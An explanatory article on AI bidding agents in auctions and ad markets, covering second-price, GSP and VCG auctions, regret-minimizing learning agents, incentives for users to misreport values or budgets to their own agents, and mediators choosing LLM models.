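# AI agents that bid for firms and users: incentives in auctions and advertising markets

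## How auctions reward honesty, and what changes when an agent bids

A bidding agent is software that takes instructions from a person or firm, called the *principal*, and turns them into bids or other actions in a market. Advertisers use such agents to buy space on search pages and websites, shoppers on eBay use a very simple kind, and some people now use a language model. The principal's instructions to the agent are the *report*, which may be a value, a budget, a cost target or a description in words. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns everyone's actions into an allocation (who gets what) and payments.

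Since the 1960s, economists have studied mechanisms that reward honesty. Most of that work assumes that people bid for themselves. When an agent bids on a principal's behalf, the principal can mislead the agent, and the agent can mislead the market. Explaining how these two problems are connected requires a little auction theory, most of which can be illustrated with a single advertiser.

### One click for sale

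Suppose a shop earns $10, on average, from each person who clicks on its ad. That $10 is its *value* for a click, the most it could pay without losing money. Its *bid* is the amount it offers, which can differ from its value. Its *payoff* is its value minus the price if it wins, and zero if it loses. Now suppose a website has one click to sell and every advertiser submits a sealed bid.

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* recommended this rule as a way to get goods to the people who value them most. Suppose a click is worth $10 to a shop and the highest rival bid is $7. If the shop bids $10, it wins, pays $7 and comes out $3 ahead. Bidding $8 or $50 would have the same result, but bidding $6 would lose the click and the $3 gain. If the highest rival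 bid is instead $12, an honest bid loses and the shop's payoff is zero. The shop could win only by bidding more than $12, and it would then pay $12 for a click worth $10.

Brown University's lecture notes, *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), prove the general result with the same two cases, where rival bids are either below or above the bidder's value. The shop's bid determines whether it wins, but not the price it pays. The shop does best if it wins whenever the price is under $10, and bidding $10 ensures this.

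Bidding one's value is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory, 2nd Edition*, calls it weakly dominant because other bids (the $8 and the $50 above) do equally well in some cases. The shop doesn't need to know how many rivals it has, what they think a click is worth or how well they bid.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no participant gains by misstating its preferences, and *strategy-proof* if that holds whatever the other participants do. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, writes the strategy-proof condition as an inequality. In slightly simpler notation, let θ be a participant's true preferences, θ′ any false version of them, r what everyone else states, F the rule that picks the outcome and u the participant's payoff.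 Then

u(F(θ, r), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, r), θ) for every θ, θ′ and r.

The statement inside F can be true or false, but the payoff always depends on the true θ.

In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the shop bids its true value of $10, it makes no profit even if it wins. To profit, it has to bid less, which economists call shading. The more it shades, the more it gains from winning but the less likely it is to win, so how much to shade depends on what its rivals bid.

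Suppose the shop has one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20 and who bids half that value. The rival's bid is then equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, so a bid of b dollars wins with probability b/10 and the shop's expected payoff is (10 − b) × b/10. A bid of $4 gives $2.40, $5 gives $2.50, $6 gives $2.40 and $9 gives only 90 cents. The shop's best bid is therefore $5, half its value. By the same reasoning, if the shop always bids half its value, the rival's best choice is to bid half its own. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each bidder, in which no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy.

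The fraction depends on the number of bidders, n. If the others all bid the same fraction of their values, the chance that a bid b beats them all is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value v therefore picks the b that maximises (v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹, which is b = v × (n − 1)/n. Vickrey derived this formula for the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. That auction is strategically the same as a first-price sealed-bid auction. The shop bids $8 against four rivals and $9 against nine.

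An equilibrium strategy is less reliable than a dominant one, because the $5 bid is right only if the shop has correct beliefs about its rival. If the rival never bid above $3, the right bid would be $3.01. The choice of format matters little to the seller, at least in this simple setting, because Vickrey found that the average price is the same under both. In the two-bidder example, that price is about $6.67, whether the winner bids honestly and pays the rival's bid or shades its bid and pays the reduced amount.

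*Regret* is the payoff a bidder loses by not choosing the best alternative action, so it depends on which alternatives are counted. If the shop bids $10 in the two-bidder first-price auction, its regret against all possible bids is $2.50. If the only other bid open to it were $9, its regret would be 90 cents. For software that bids thousands of times, researchers usually compare the total payoff with what the best fixed bid would have earned over the same rounds.

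### Several ad slots

A search page has room for several ads, and the top position draws more clicks than the ones below. The early auctions for these positions were first-price, meaning that each advertiser paid what it had bid. GoTo, later Overture and then part of Yahoo, began selling search ads by the click this way in 1997. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) uses an example that fits the shop to show why bids in these auctions kept changing. Two slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The shop is the $10 advertiser. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, and the shop bids $2.02 for the top one. The $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, the shop with $2.04, and so on. The bids never settle because, at any set of bids, at least one advertiser would gain by changing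 its own.

Advertisers could change their bids at any moment, so whoever reacted fastest had the advantage, and advertisers spent money on bidding robots. These robots were bidding agents too, and defects in the auction had created the demand for them. They could also hurt the seller. If only the shop had a fast robot, the $4 advertiser would gain nothing by bidding above $2.01, and the search engine would collect about $2 per click, however much the top two advertisers valued each click.

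Google introduced a different rule, the *generalized second-price auction* (GSP), in February 2002. Advertisers get slots in order of their bids, and each pays the bid of the advertiser just below. With honest bids, the shop pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour, and the $4 advertiser pays $2 a click, or $200 an hour. GSP resembles a second-price auction, and is identical to one when there is only one slot. In this example, honest bidding happens to be an equilibrium.

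Honest bidding is no longer the most profitable choice when the slots get nearly the same number of clicks. Edelman and colleagues show this by raising the second slot from 100 clicks an hour to 199 and changing nothing else. A shop that bids its true value of $10 a click wins the top slot, pays $4 a click and earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592, because it loses only one click an hour and pays half as much for each. With several slots, a bidder can lower its price by bidding less and winning a cheaper slot, which is impossible in a one-slot auction.

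The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, removes the temptation by charging each bidder for the harm its presence does to the others, measured by their bids. In the original example, the slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. If the shop were absent, the $4 advertiser would move up and gain 100 clicks, worth $400 to it, and the $2 advertiser would get the second slot, with 100 clicks worth $200. The shop therefore pays $600 an hour, or $3 a click. The $4 advertiser keeps only the $2 advertiser off the page, so it pays $200 an hour.

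In the version with 199 clicks, the VCG price of the top slot is $402, which is $4 for the one click that the $4 advertiser loses plus $398 for the 199 clicks that the $2 advertiser loses. An honest shop earns $2,000 − $402 = $1,598. Dropping to the second slot would earn it $1,592, or $6 less, whereas the same move gained it $392 under GSP. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy under VCG, as it is in the one-slot second-price auction.

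Edelman and colleagues prove that GSP nonetheless has an equilibrium in which every advertiser gets the same position and makes the same payment as under VCG. In the original example, the $4 advertiser bids $3 in this equilibrium, so the shop pays $600. The $3 bid depends on the other advertisers' values and on the clicks at each position. Under GSP the bidders or their software have to work this out, whereas under VCG the auctioneer does the calculation.

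*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014), written from inside Google, reports that the company seriously considered switching to VCG in the summer of 2002 but dropped the idea. Its engineers were busy with the existing auction, which was growing fast, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers used to shading their bids would have had to raise them. Ten years later Google adopted a version of VCG for ads on other companies' web pages. One reason was that those ads also competed in outside exchanges, which at the time mostly ran second-price auctions. Bidding true value is sensible in any truthful auction, so advertisers could use the same bid in Google's auction and in those exchanges, without the adjustment that a bid shaded for GSP would need.

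Real ad auctions also take into account how likely people are to click on each ad. A site that charges by the click earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks on, so ranking by bid alone can waste the best position. Google multiplied each bid by a "quality score", which at first was the ad's estimated click rate, and charged each advertiser the smallest amount per click that would keep its place. Suppose the shop bids $10 and 2 in 100 viewers click on its ad, while a rival bids $12 and 1 in 100 click on its ad. The shop scores 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 and the rival 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The shop ranks first despite its lower bid and pays 0.12/0.02 = $6 a click. Google later added the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's web page to the quality score, which made the score harder for advertisers to work out.

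### The revelation principle

Bidders tend to bid below their true values in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. However, according to the *revelation principle*, which several economists developed between 1973 and 1979, a designer can replicate any mechanism's equilibrium outcome with another mechanism that asks participants for their preferences directly and makes honest answers an equilibrium.

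The proof is by construction, and the two-bidder first-price auction illustrates it. The website adds a program that halves each advertiser's stated value and enters the result as a bid. If the shop states its true value of $10, the program bids $5, which is what the shop would have bid itself, and the shop's expected payoff is $2.50. If the shop states $12 or $8 instead, the program bids $6 or $4, and the expected payoff falls to $2.40. The shop therefore does best by stating its true value, because the program already shades the bid for it.

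Theorists use the revelation principle mainly to save work, since they can look for the best mechanism among only those that reward honest reports. Taken literally, the program is a bidding agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) makes this connection and describes delegated bidding as the revelation principle "run in production". The textbook construction needs somebody who has worked out the equilibrium, knows how the participants' values are distributed, can be trusted to run the program and has a way to receive a full description of each participant's preferences. Designers seldom have all of that. Dube argues that modern agents supply it in practice by learning from data how to bid and by accepting a short report instead of a complete plan. The construction also assumes that the program works for the participant, which may not be true of an agent built by someone else.

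### Principal, agent, mechanism

Delegated bidding is older than software. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, found a New York stamp dealer who in 1878 offered to represent absent collectors' bids on the auction floor for free, and a Massachusetts firm that in 1893 sold stamps by post for slightly more than the second-highest bid, 68 years before Vickrey's article. eBay automated delegated bidding. The buyer enters a maximum, and the site raises the buyer's bid only as far as it must to stay ahead. LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction*, a textbook chapter, treats the second-price auction as the foundation of eBay's design. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in the *Science* article *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, argued that markets of artificial agents would need rules designed for them, and that economic theory might fit such agents better than it fits people, because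 they could come closer to the rationality the theory assumes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) repeats the call for such rules, describing the design of mechanisms and institutions for AI agents as a fundamentally economic problem.

The principal sends a report to the agent, the agent sends a bid to the mechanism, and the mechanism sets the allocation and the payments. This raises two questions, whether the agent bids well and whether the principal gains by misleading its own agent. The shop example shows how separate these questions are. The shop now has one of two crude agents, one that bids whatever value the shop reports and one that bids half of it. As before, the single rival has a value between $0 and $20, and it bids its full value in the second-price auction and half its value in the first-price auction.

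| Auction | What the agent bids | Shop's expected payoff if it reports $10 | Shop's best report | Expected payoff from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | The reported value | $2.50 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Second-price | Half the reported value | $1.88 | $20 | $2.50 |
| First-price | The reported value | $0 | $5 | $2.50 |
| First-price | Half the reported value | $2.50 | $10 | $2.50 |

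If an agent bids the shop's true value in a first-price auction, it is honest towards the market, but the shop has a reason to understate its value to the agent, because winning at full value leaves no profit. The shop can safely tell the agent its true value if the agent shades the bid, though this hides the value from the market. Dube works out the cases in which the agent bids the reported value, for any distribution of rival bids. The gain from misreporting in the first-price auction is the profit on the best shaded bid times the chance that it wins, here $5 × ½ = $2.50.

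Besides failing because it is too crude, an agent may fail because it also serves someone else. A *loyal agent* picks the available action that is best for its principal, and the stamp trade had plenty of experience with disloyal ones. Jeff Purser, who ran stamp auctions in the 1980s, promised postal bidders that they would pay one step above the next-highest bid. Lucking-Reiley prints Purser's account of charging a trusting elderly customer the full bid on every lot because a bank loan was due. Purser's wife objected, and the couple recalculated the invoices. A veteran collector told Lucking-Reiley that he kept his postal bids conservative because he was wary of what an auctioneer might do with a high one. Understating one's maximum is a sensible defence when the person who receives it also works for the seller. Independent agents who attended auctions for a commission of 1 to 5 percent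 had less reason to cheat, since an auctioneer typically took around 25 percent of the price.

Online advertising has the same conflict of interest. The usual agent is an *auto-bidder*, which receives a budget or a cost target and sets the bids. The platform that sells the ads usually runs it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, expect that if a platform's agent served the platform at the advertisers' expense, another company would offer them a better one. That depends on advertisers being able to tell that the agent is working against them, and on the platform allowing outside software. Edelman and colleagues report that as early as 2006, search engines required bidding software to obtain their authorisation, and Yahoo limited how often an advertiser could change its bid.

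When honesty is provably the dominant strategy, a program with a fixed rule can simply bid honestly. A language model generates its bid as text, so whether it bids well has to be tested. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of markets that pair participants with one another, notes that such agents may follow formal instructions more consistently than people do, but that their behaviour may also vary with the prompt, the context and the model. A strategy-proof auction could therefore still receive poor bids, even if firms and users report their values honestly to their agents.

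The table also holds the rival's behaviour fixed while the shop tries different reports, but many bidding agents learn from what the others do. If the shop changes its report, its agent bids differently and the rival's agent adapts. The shop may profit from that adaptation even when its own agent is doing its best. Kolumbus and Nisan describe this as a "meta-game" between the users, in which each user chooses what to report to its agent and receives the long-run average payoff from the agents' bidding. They call such a game manipulation-free if honest reports by everyone form an equilibrium. Their *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) shows that with such agents the usual ranking of the two auctions reverses: users do best to tell their agents the truth in a first-price auction, and can gain by lying to them in a second-price one.

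## Learning agents that are told their user's value

In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, two users each report a value to their own agent once, and the agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. The users' true values don't change. Each agent tries to earn as much as it can, assuming its user's report is true. Real advertisers more often report a budget or a cost target, but a single value is easier to analyse.

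The agents are *regret-minimizing*, meaning their average regret per auction, measured against the best fixed bid, shrinks towards zero as the series of auctions gets longer. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, and Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large ad auctions in which the bids were largely consistent with it.

### Multiplicative weights

Most of their simulations use an algorithm called *multiplicative weights*. Suppose a user reports that a click is worth 50 cents, and the agent can bid any whole number of cents from 0 to 50. The agent then works as follows:

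1. Give every possible bid the same weight.
2. Pick a bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the auction, work out what each possible bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid.
4. Increase the weight of each bid according to those earnings, and return to step 2.

Suppose the auction is second-price and the rival bids 20 cents. Any bid above 20 cents would have won and earned 30 cents, and any bid below 20 cents would have earned nothing. If the agent raises each bid's weight by 10 percent (the *learning rate*) for every dollar that bid would have earned, it multiplies the weights of the winning bids by 1.03 and leaves the others unchanged. One auction changes the weights only slightly, but over thousands of auctions the bids that keep earning more end up with most of the weight.

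If the rival instead bids 80 cents, every bid from 0 to 50 cents would lose and earn nothing. None of the weights change, so an agent that always loses learns nothing.

### Why the winner pays too little in a second-price auction

Kolumbus and Nisan simulate two users with values of 1 and 0.5 (say, $1 and 50 cents). Both users report their values honestly to their agents. At first the agents bid almost at random, and the 50-cent agent wins some of the auctions. The $1 agent always wins when it bids above 50 cents, but its lower bids sometimes lose auctions it could have won at a profit, so its weights shift to the bids above 50 cents. These bids all earn the same amount because the winner pays the rival's bid, so the $1 agent ends up choosing evenly among them.

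From then on, the 50-cent agent loses every auction and its weights stop changing. Its early wins made higher bids somewhat more likely, but it still often bids low. Bidding the full 50 cents is a dominant strategy, but the agent stops getting evidence of this before it learns to do so. It has no regret from the later auctions, since no bid of 50 cents or less would have won them.

The $1 user therefore pays less on average than the 50 cents that honest bidding would produce. If the 50-cent agent spread its bids evenly between 0 and 50 cents, the average price would be 25 cents. The simulated average is about 27 cents. With another common algorithm, "follow the perturbed leader", it is about 26 cents.

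Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the same thing happens with any two different values when both agents use multiplicative weights. The 50-cent agent continues to bid 50 cents some of the time, so the $1 agent's low bids keep losing auctions that a higher bid would have won. The $1 agent soon stops making those bids, which limits how often the 50-cent agent can win and therefore how far its weights can move.

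The low price gives users a reason to lie. Suppose a user's true value is 40 cents and the rival reports 50 cents. If the user is honest, the agent almost always loses and the user earns nothing. If the user reports $1, the agents behave as in the simulation above. The user wins almost every auction, pays about 27 cents and makes a real profit of about 13 cents each time. The lie is profitable only because it changes what the rival's agent learns. Against a rival who always bid 50 cents, it would lose the user 10 cents per auction.

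The user gains even more by exaggerating their value further. With a higher report, the user's agent makes fewer low bids at the start, the rival's agent has fewer wins to learn from, and the price falls towards 25 cents.

The rival can lie too. If the higher report is very large, the price settles at about half of the lower one. The user whose value is 40 cents would therefore lose money by reporting a very large value if the rival reported much more than 80 cents. Below that level, the user's best response is to report as much as possible, and the rival, who loses anyway, has no reason to prefer any one report. The game between the users therefore has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to predict which one would occur or how much the seller would earn.

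### Why honesty pays in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the $1 agent is no longer indifferent among its winning bids. It earns 49 cents if it wins with a bid of 51 cents but only 10 cents if it wins with a bid of 90 cents, so its weights shift towards the lowest bid that wins reliably. If it bids much below 50 cents, the 50-cent agent can win at a profit by bidding slightly more, and it learns from those wins to bid higher. The 50-cent agent ends up bidding close to its value, and the $1 agent wins at a price of about 50 cents.

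That is the standard outcome of a second-price auction, so the users have the same incentives as they would in one. The user who values winning at 40 cents but reports $1 now wins, pays about 50 cents and loses about 10 cents each time. A user who values winning at $1 gains nothing by understating, because the agent already bids below the reported value. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for both users, apart from possible gains from misreporting that become negligible over a long series of auctions.

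The proof covers *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose a bid that has done much worse than another so far. Multiplicative weights is one of them. The proof also assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down. This happened in the simulations, and Kolumbus and Nisan suspect it always happens with multiplicative weights.

Low regret alone would not be enough. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two users who each value the item at $1. Their agents always bid the same amount as each other, and that amount is 0, 46, 64 or 73 cents equally often. Neither agent could earn more with a fixed bid, yet the average price is only about 46 cents. Someone could deliberately program regret-minimizing agents to follow such a schedule.

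### How far the reversal extends

The theorems concern two bidders with fixed values, whose agents never bid above the reported value. The multiplicative-weights agents also learn after each auction what every other bid they could have made would have earned. Kolumbus and Nisan measured prices over runs of 50,000 auctions, so the results may be weak evidence about an agent that bids only a few times.

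The most important assumption is probably that the same user always has the higher value. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies bidders whose values are drawn from a probability distribution and whose agents explore at first. Under these conditions, mean-based agents learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions. When values change between auctions, an agent that usually loses will sometimes have the higher value, so it keeps learning. Kolumbus and Nisan expect real ad auctions, which have many advertisers and changing participants, to lose less revenue than their simulations suggest.

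*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the losing agent in a second-price auction learns to bid its value if its learning rate is sufficiently higher than the winner's. If the rates are equal, it keeps underbidding. The paper also reports the same underbidding in a broad class of truthful auctions that don't use randomness.

They propose adding a little randomness. For example, in one auction out of a hundred, the seller could pick a bidder at random, draw a random price and sell to that bidder if its bid is above the price. An agent told that its user's value is 50 cents would then miss some profitable purchases if it bid too low, so its weights would keep moving towards 50 cents. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based agents learn to bid truthfully in auctions of this kind, where an honest bid is strictly better than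 any other, and that users then gain almost nothing in the long run by lying to their agents. However, the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. A seller can make this less frequent by using a randomized auction while the agents are learning and an ordinary second-price auction afterwards.

The favorable result for first-price auctions doesn't carry over to pages with several ad slots. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate a first-price auction for two slots, the lower of which gets half as many clicks, with two users who both value a click at $1. They have no proof of how the agents behave, but they found formulas that closely match the simulations. In equilibrium, one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about 54 cents. The seller gets 11 percent of the total value, compared with 31 percent if both users are honest, and the users keep the other 89 percent.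 Each user would rather be the one with the high report, but if both report very high values, both lose money.

No published study appears to have tested the reversal with language-model agents. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examine how language models bid, but not whether a user would gain by giving the model a false value. The first includes a version with repeated rounds in which the model sees past bids and profits. Dube, who treats the reversal as one case of a more general rule, did find that reporting an inflated value to a language model benefited the user, but only under a bid cap added for the experiment.

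The result of such a test is hard to predict. A language model may already know, without having to learn it from wins, that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction. If so, a user could no longer lower the price by exaggerating their value. A model that relied mostly on its own record of wins and losses might underbid much as multiplicative weights does. A useful experiment would keep two users' values fixed over many rounds, vary what one of them tells their model, and compare that user's true profit in the two auction formats.

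### Lying to an agent outside auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, shows that the problem also arises outside auctions. One of its examples is *Cournot competition*, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the market price falls as total output rises. If we multiply the paper's numbers by 120 to avoid fractions, the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units, and each firm's cost is $60 per unit. Each firm reports its cost to an agent, and the agents then choose quantities repeatedly. In this game, the average behaviour of any regret-minimizing agents approaches the equilibrium for the reported costs.

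| Cost reported by firm A | Cost reported by firm B | Units made by A and B | Price | True profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| $45 | $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| $48 | $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

If firm A understates its cost as $45, its agent produces more than it should, given A's true cost and B's output. This in effect commits A to a high output. The extra output lowers the price, and B's agent responds by cutting production from 20 units to 15, which more than makes up for A's loss from overproducing. A's agent would not do this by itself, because it only looks for the best response to what B's agent has been doing. Kolumbus and Nisan describe the user as having a "theory of mind" about the agents that the agents lack.

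Firm B has the same temptation. When both firms choose their best reports, each reports $48 and earns $288, less than the $400 it would have earned if both had been honest. Their customers benefit from the lower price. In other cases, a firm with much lower costs can exaggerate its advantage enough to drive its competitor out of the market.

Lying doesn't always hurt the users as a group. In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In a variant of this game, either player can gain by lying alone, but in equilibrium both earn the same as if they had told the truth. In some other games, both end up better off than if they had told the truth. This can happen even when one player has a dominant strategy, because that player may gain by having its agent play something else, which changes how the other agent responds. A designer therefore can't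 assume that a game that is safe for people to play directly is also safe to play through learning agents.

### Choosing which agent to use

Users can often choose the agent as well as what to tell it. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) models players who each write a prompt for a language model, and defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts that neither player would gain by changing. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, also consider the choice of model and tools. They ask what a *mediator*, such as the platform where the agents meet, could do when individually sensible choices lead to a bad result for everyone.

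In their first example, agents negotiate a contract for two firms, which can be called a supplier and a buyer. Each firm can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The buyer can also give its agent a market-price tool, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts bargaining power to the buyer. Whatever the other firm does, the supplier prefers the cheap model and the buyer prefers the cheap model with the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had used strong models without the tool, the supplier would have received 3.91 and the buyer 4.23.

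The mediator could ban the tool. Both firms would still choose cheap models, but the total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The supplier would get 4.62 and the buyer 3.85, so the buyer would be slightly worse off than without the ban.

A mediator can also offer payments. Suppose two firms' agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. Each firm prefers a different one, but a mismatch would hurt both. The mediator promises a large payment to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the best choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both firms, which treats them equally. A platform that knows more than the firms about what its users want could also influence the firms' choices by deciding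 how much of that information to reveal.

Madmon and Tennenholtz gave these examples in the first version of the paper, in December 2025. The 2026 revision adds a case based on data from simulated bargaining between 13 language models. If two people could each choose any of the 13, the only equilibrium would be for one to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both people to Google's Gemini models, excluding one older model, would raise their combined payoff by about 11 percent. If the older model were allowed, there would be a second equilibrium in which they did worse than with no mediator. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving vouchers to people who followed the recommendation, would raise the combined payoff by about 30 percent. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff.

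These figures are calculated from average bargaining results, and no real users chose models or responded to vouchers. The mediator also needs to know in advance how every pair of models performs, and those results would need updating whenever a new model came out.

Deciding whose payoffs to count is also difficult. In the second-price auctions above, false reports can help bidders by lowering the price, but the seller loses that money. A mediator that tries to maximise only the bidders' combined payoff could therefore help them collude. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can harm outsiders and suggest including those outsiders in the model as players. In an auction, this would mean counting the seller's revenue too.

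## Auto-bidders that are given a budget or a cost target

Unlike Kolumbus and Nisan's agents, which try to make a profit, an auto-bidder with a budget or a cost target tries to win as many clicks or sales as it can within that limit. When several auto-bidders compete, an advertiser can sometimes win more by reporting a smaller budget, so advertisers may have a reason to understate their budgets.

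### The auto-bidder's problem

Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of limit, according to Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey written at Google. A budget caps total spending. A target CPA caps the average price of a sale or other conversion. Suppose a shop can bid on many *queries*, which are searches with one ad slot each. For each query, let v be the number of sales the shop expects if it wins, p the price of winning, and x either 1 (it wins) or 0 (it loses). The auto-bidder's problem is to

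maximise Σ v·x, subject to Σ p·x ≤ B or Σ p·x ≤ T × Σ v·x,

where B is the budget and T is the target CPA. An advertiser can also set both limits.

For this agent, spending matters only because it is limited. If it has a budget of $1,000, it will spend the last $100 on one more sale, even if that sale earns the shop only $20. Economists call such a bidder a value maximiser. The approach suits advertisers who find it hard to say what a sale is worth in dollars. The survey cites data from an online ad market in which some buyers behaved as if they had a required return.

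Here is a small example with three queries.

| Query | Expected sales | Price of winning | Price per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $2.00 | $20 |
| B | 0.05 | $1.50 | $30 |
| C | 0.02 | $1.00 | $50 |

With a budget of $4, the auto-bidder should buy A and B for $3.50. It should make the same choice with a target CPA of $25. Query B costs $30 per sale, but A brings the average for the two down to $23.33. Adding C would raise the average to $26.47, above the target.

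In a second-price auction, the auto-bidder can do this by *uniform bidding*, which means setting each bid by multiplying the query's expected sales by the same number. With a multiplier of $40 per sale, it bids $4 for A, $2 for B and 80 cents for C. It wins the first two and pays $3.50. Any multiplier between $30 and $50 would give the same result.

Uniform bidding works here because the shop's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays. The agent in effect chooses from a list of fixed prices, and it gets the most from its budget by taking the cheapest sales first. It therefore needs only a cut-off price per sale. Bidding the cut-off times the expected sales wins every query below the cut-off and none above it. The survey gives the formula for an advertiser with both limits:

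bid = v × (1 + α₁T) / (α₁ + α₂)

Here α₁ is how many more sales the agent could win if the target were one dollar looser, and α₂ is the same measure for the budget. If a limit isn't binding, its α is zero. An agent limited only by its budget therefore bids v/α₂, and the target doesn't affect its bids.

Real auto-bidders don't know the prices in advance. They can start with a guess at the multiplier, then lower it when they spend too fast and raise it when they spend too slowly. Google's system seems to work similarly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* that a Google product manager said bids on steady campaigns change in proportion to a new target.

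In a first-price auction, uniform bidding is no longer the best method. Bids of $4 and $2 would win A and B but cost $6, over the $4 budget. The multiplier has to be above $30 to win B, and the two queries would then cost more than $4.50 in total. The shop can therefore afford only A with a single multiplier, although separate bids of $2.01 and $1.51 would win both queries for $3.52. In general, a single multiplier is optimal only if the auction is truthful, as the second-price auction is.

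### A smaller budget that wins more

The shop's example used fixed prices, but in a real auction prices depend on the other agents' bids, which can change when one advertiser changes its report. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) models this in two stages. Advertisers report their limits, then the agents bid until they reach an equilibrium. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if no advertiser gains by misstating its limit to its agent.

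The main example has two advertisers and four queries, which are sold in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of $49. Each advertiser's agent uses one multiplier for all four queries and never bids above the advertiser's value.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
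| **Advertiser 1 reports $20** | | | | |
| Advertiser 1's bids (multiplier 0.70) | 1.47 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| Advertiser 2's bids (multiplier 0.91) | 0.91 | 18.20 | 22.75 | 91 |
| **Advertiser 1 reports $10** | | | | |
| Advertiser 1's bids (multiplier 1) | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2's bids (multiplier 10/46) | 0.22 | 4.35 | 5.43 | 21.74 |

If advertiser 1 is honest, it wins queries 1 and 2, worth $42.10 to it, and pays $19.11. Advertiser 2 wins queries 3 and 4 for $35. Neither agent can afford to raise its multiplier enough to win another query. Winning query 3 would bring advertiser 1's spending to $41.86, and winning query 2 would bring advertiser 2's to $63.

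If advertiser 1 reports a budget of only $10, it can win queries 1, 2 and 3, worth $72.10, and pay exactly $10. Advertiser 2 wins query 4 for $20. This is also an equilibrium, because neither advertiser has enough budget left to win another query. Query 4 would cost advertiser 1 another $21.74, and query 3 would cost advertiser 2 another $30, when it has only $29 left. Advertiser 1 gets 71 percent more value for about half the money.

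The lower report helps only because advertiser 2's agent cuts its bids by about three quarters, which lets advertiser 1 afford three queries. The agent loses nothing by cutting its bids, because any multiplier above 0.2 wins it only query 4, at the same price of $20.

The lower report also makes the original split impossible. With $10, advertiser 1 can pay for queries 1 and 2 only if advertiser 2's multiplier is at most 0.48. Advertiser 2 would then still win query 3 only if advertiser 1's multiplier were below 0.40. But in that case queries 2, 3 and 4 would cost advertiser 2 less than $36 in total, so its agent would take query 2 as well.

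However, advertiser 1 might also win three queries for $10 if it is honest, because the last pair of multipliers in the table is also an equilibrium when advertiser 1 reports $20. Alimohammadi and colleagues compare the false report with what they treat as the worst honest equilibrium. The false report also allows a second allocation, although they state that it leads to only one. In this second allocation, advertiser 1's multiplier is 0.49, advertiser 2's is 1, and advertiser 1 wins only query 1, worth $2.10. Winning query 2 as well would raise advertiser 1's spending from $1 to $21, which is too much under either report, and advertiser 2 would have to bid above its value to take query 1.

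Reporting honestly can therefore give advertiser 1 a value of $2.10, $42.10 or $72.10, while falsely reporting $10 can give it $2.10 or $72.10. The false report removes the $42.10 outcome, which could help or hurt. If the agents start from the honest split and take turns choosing their best multipliers, the false report leaves advertiser 1 worse off. Its agent gives up query 2 to get within $10, advertiser 2's agent takes that query, and advertiser 1 ends up with only query 1.

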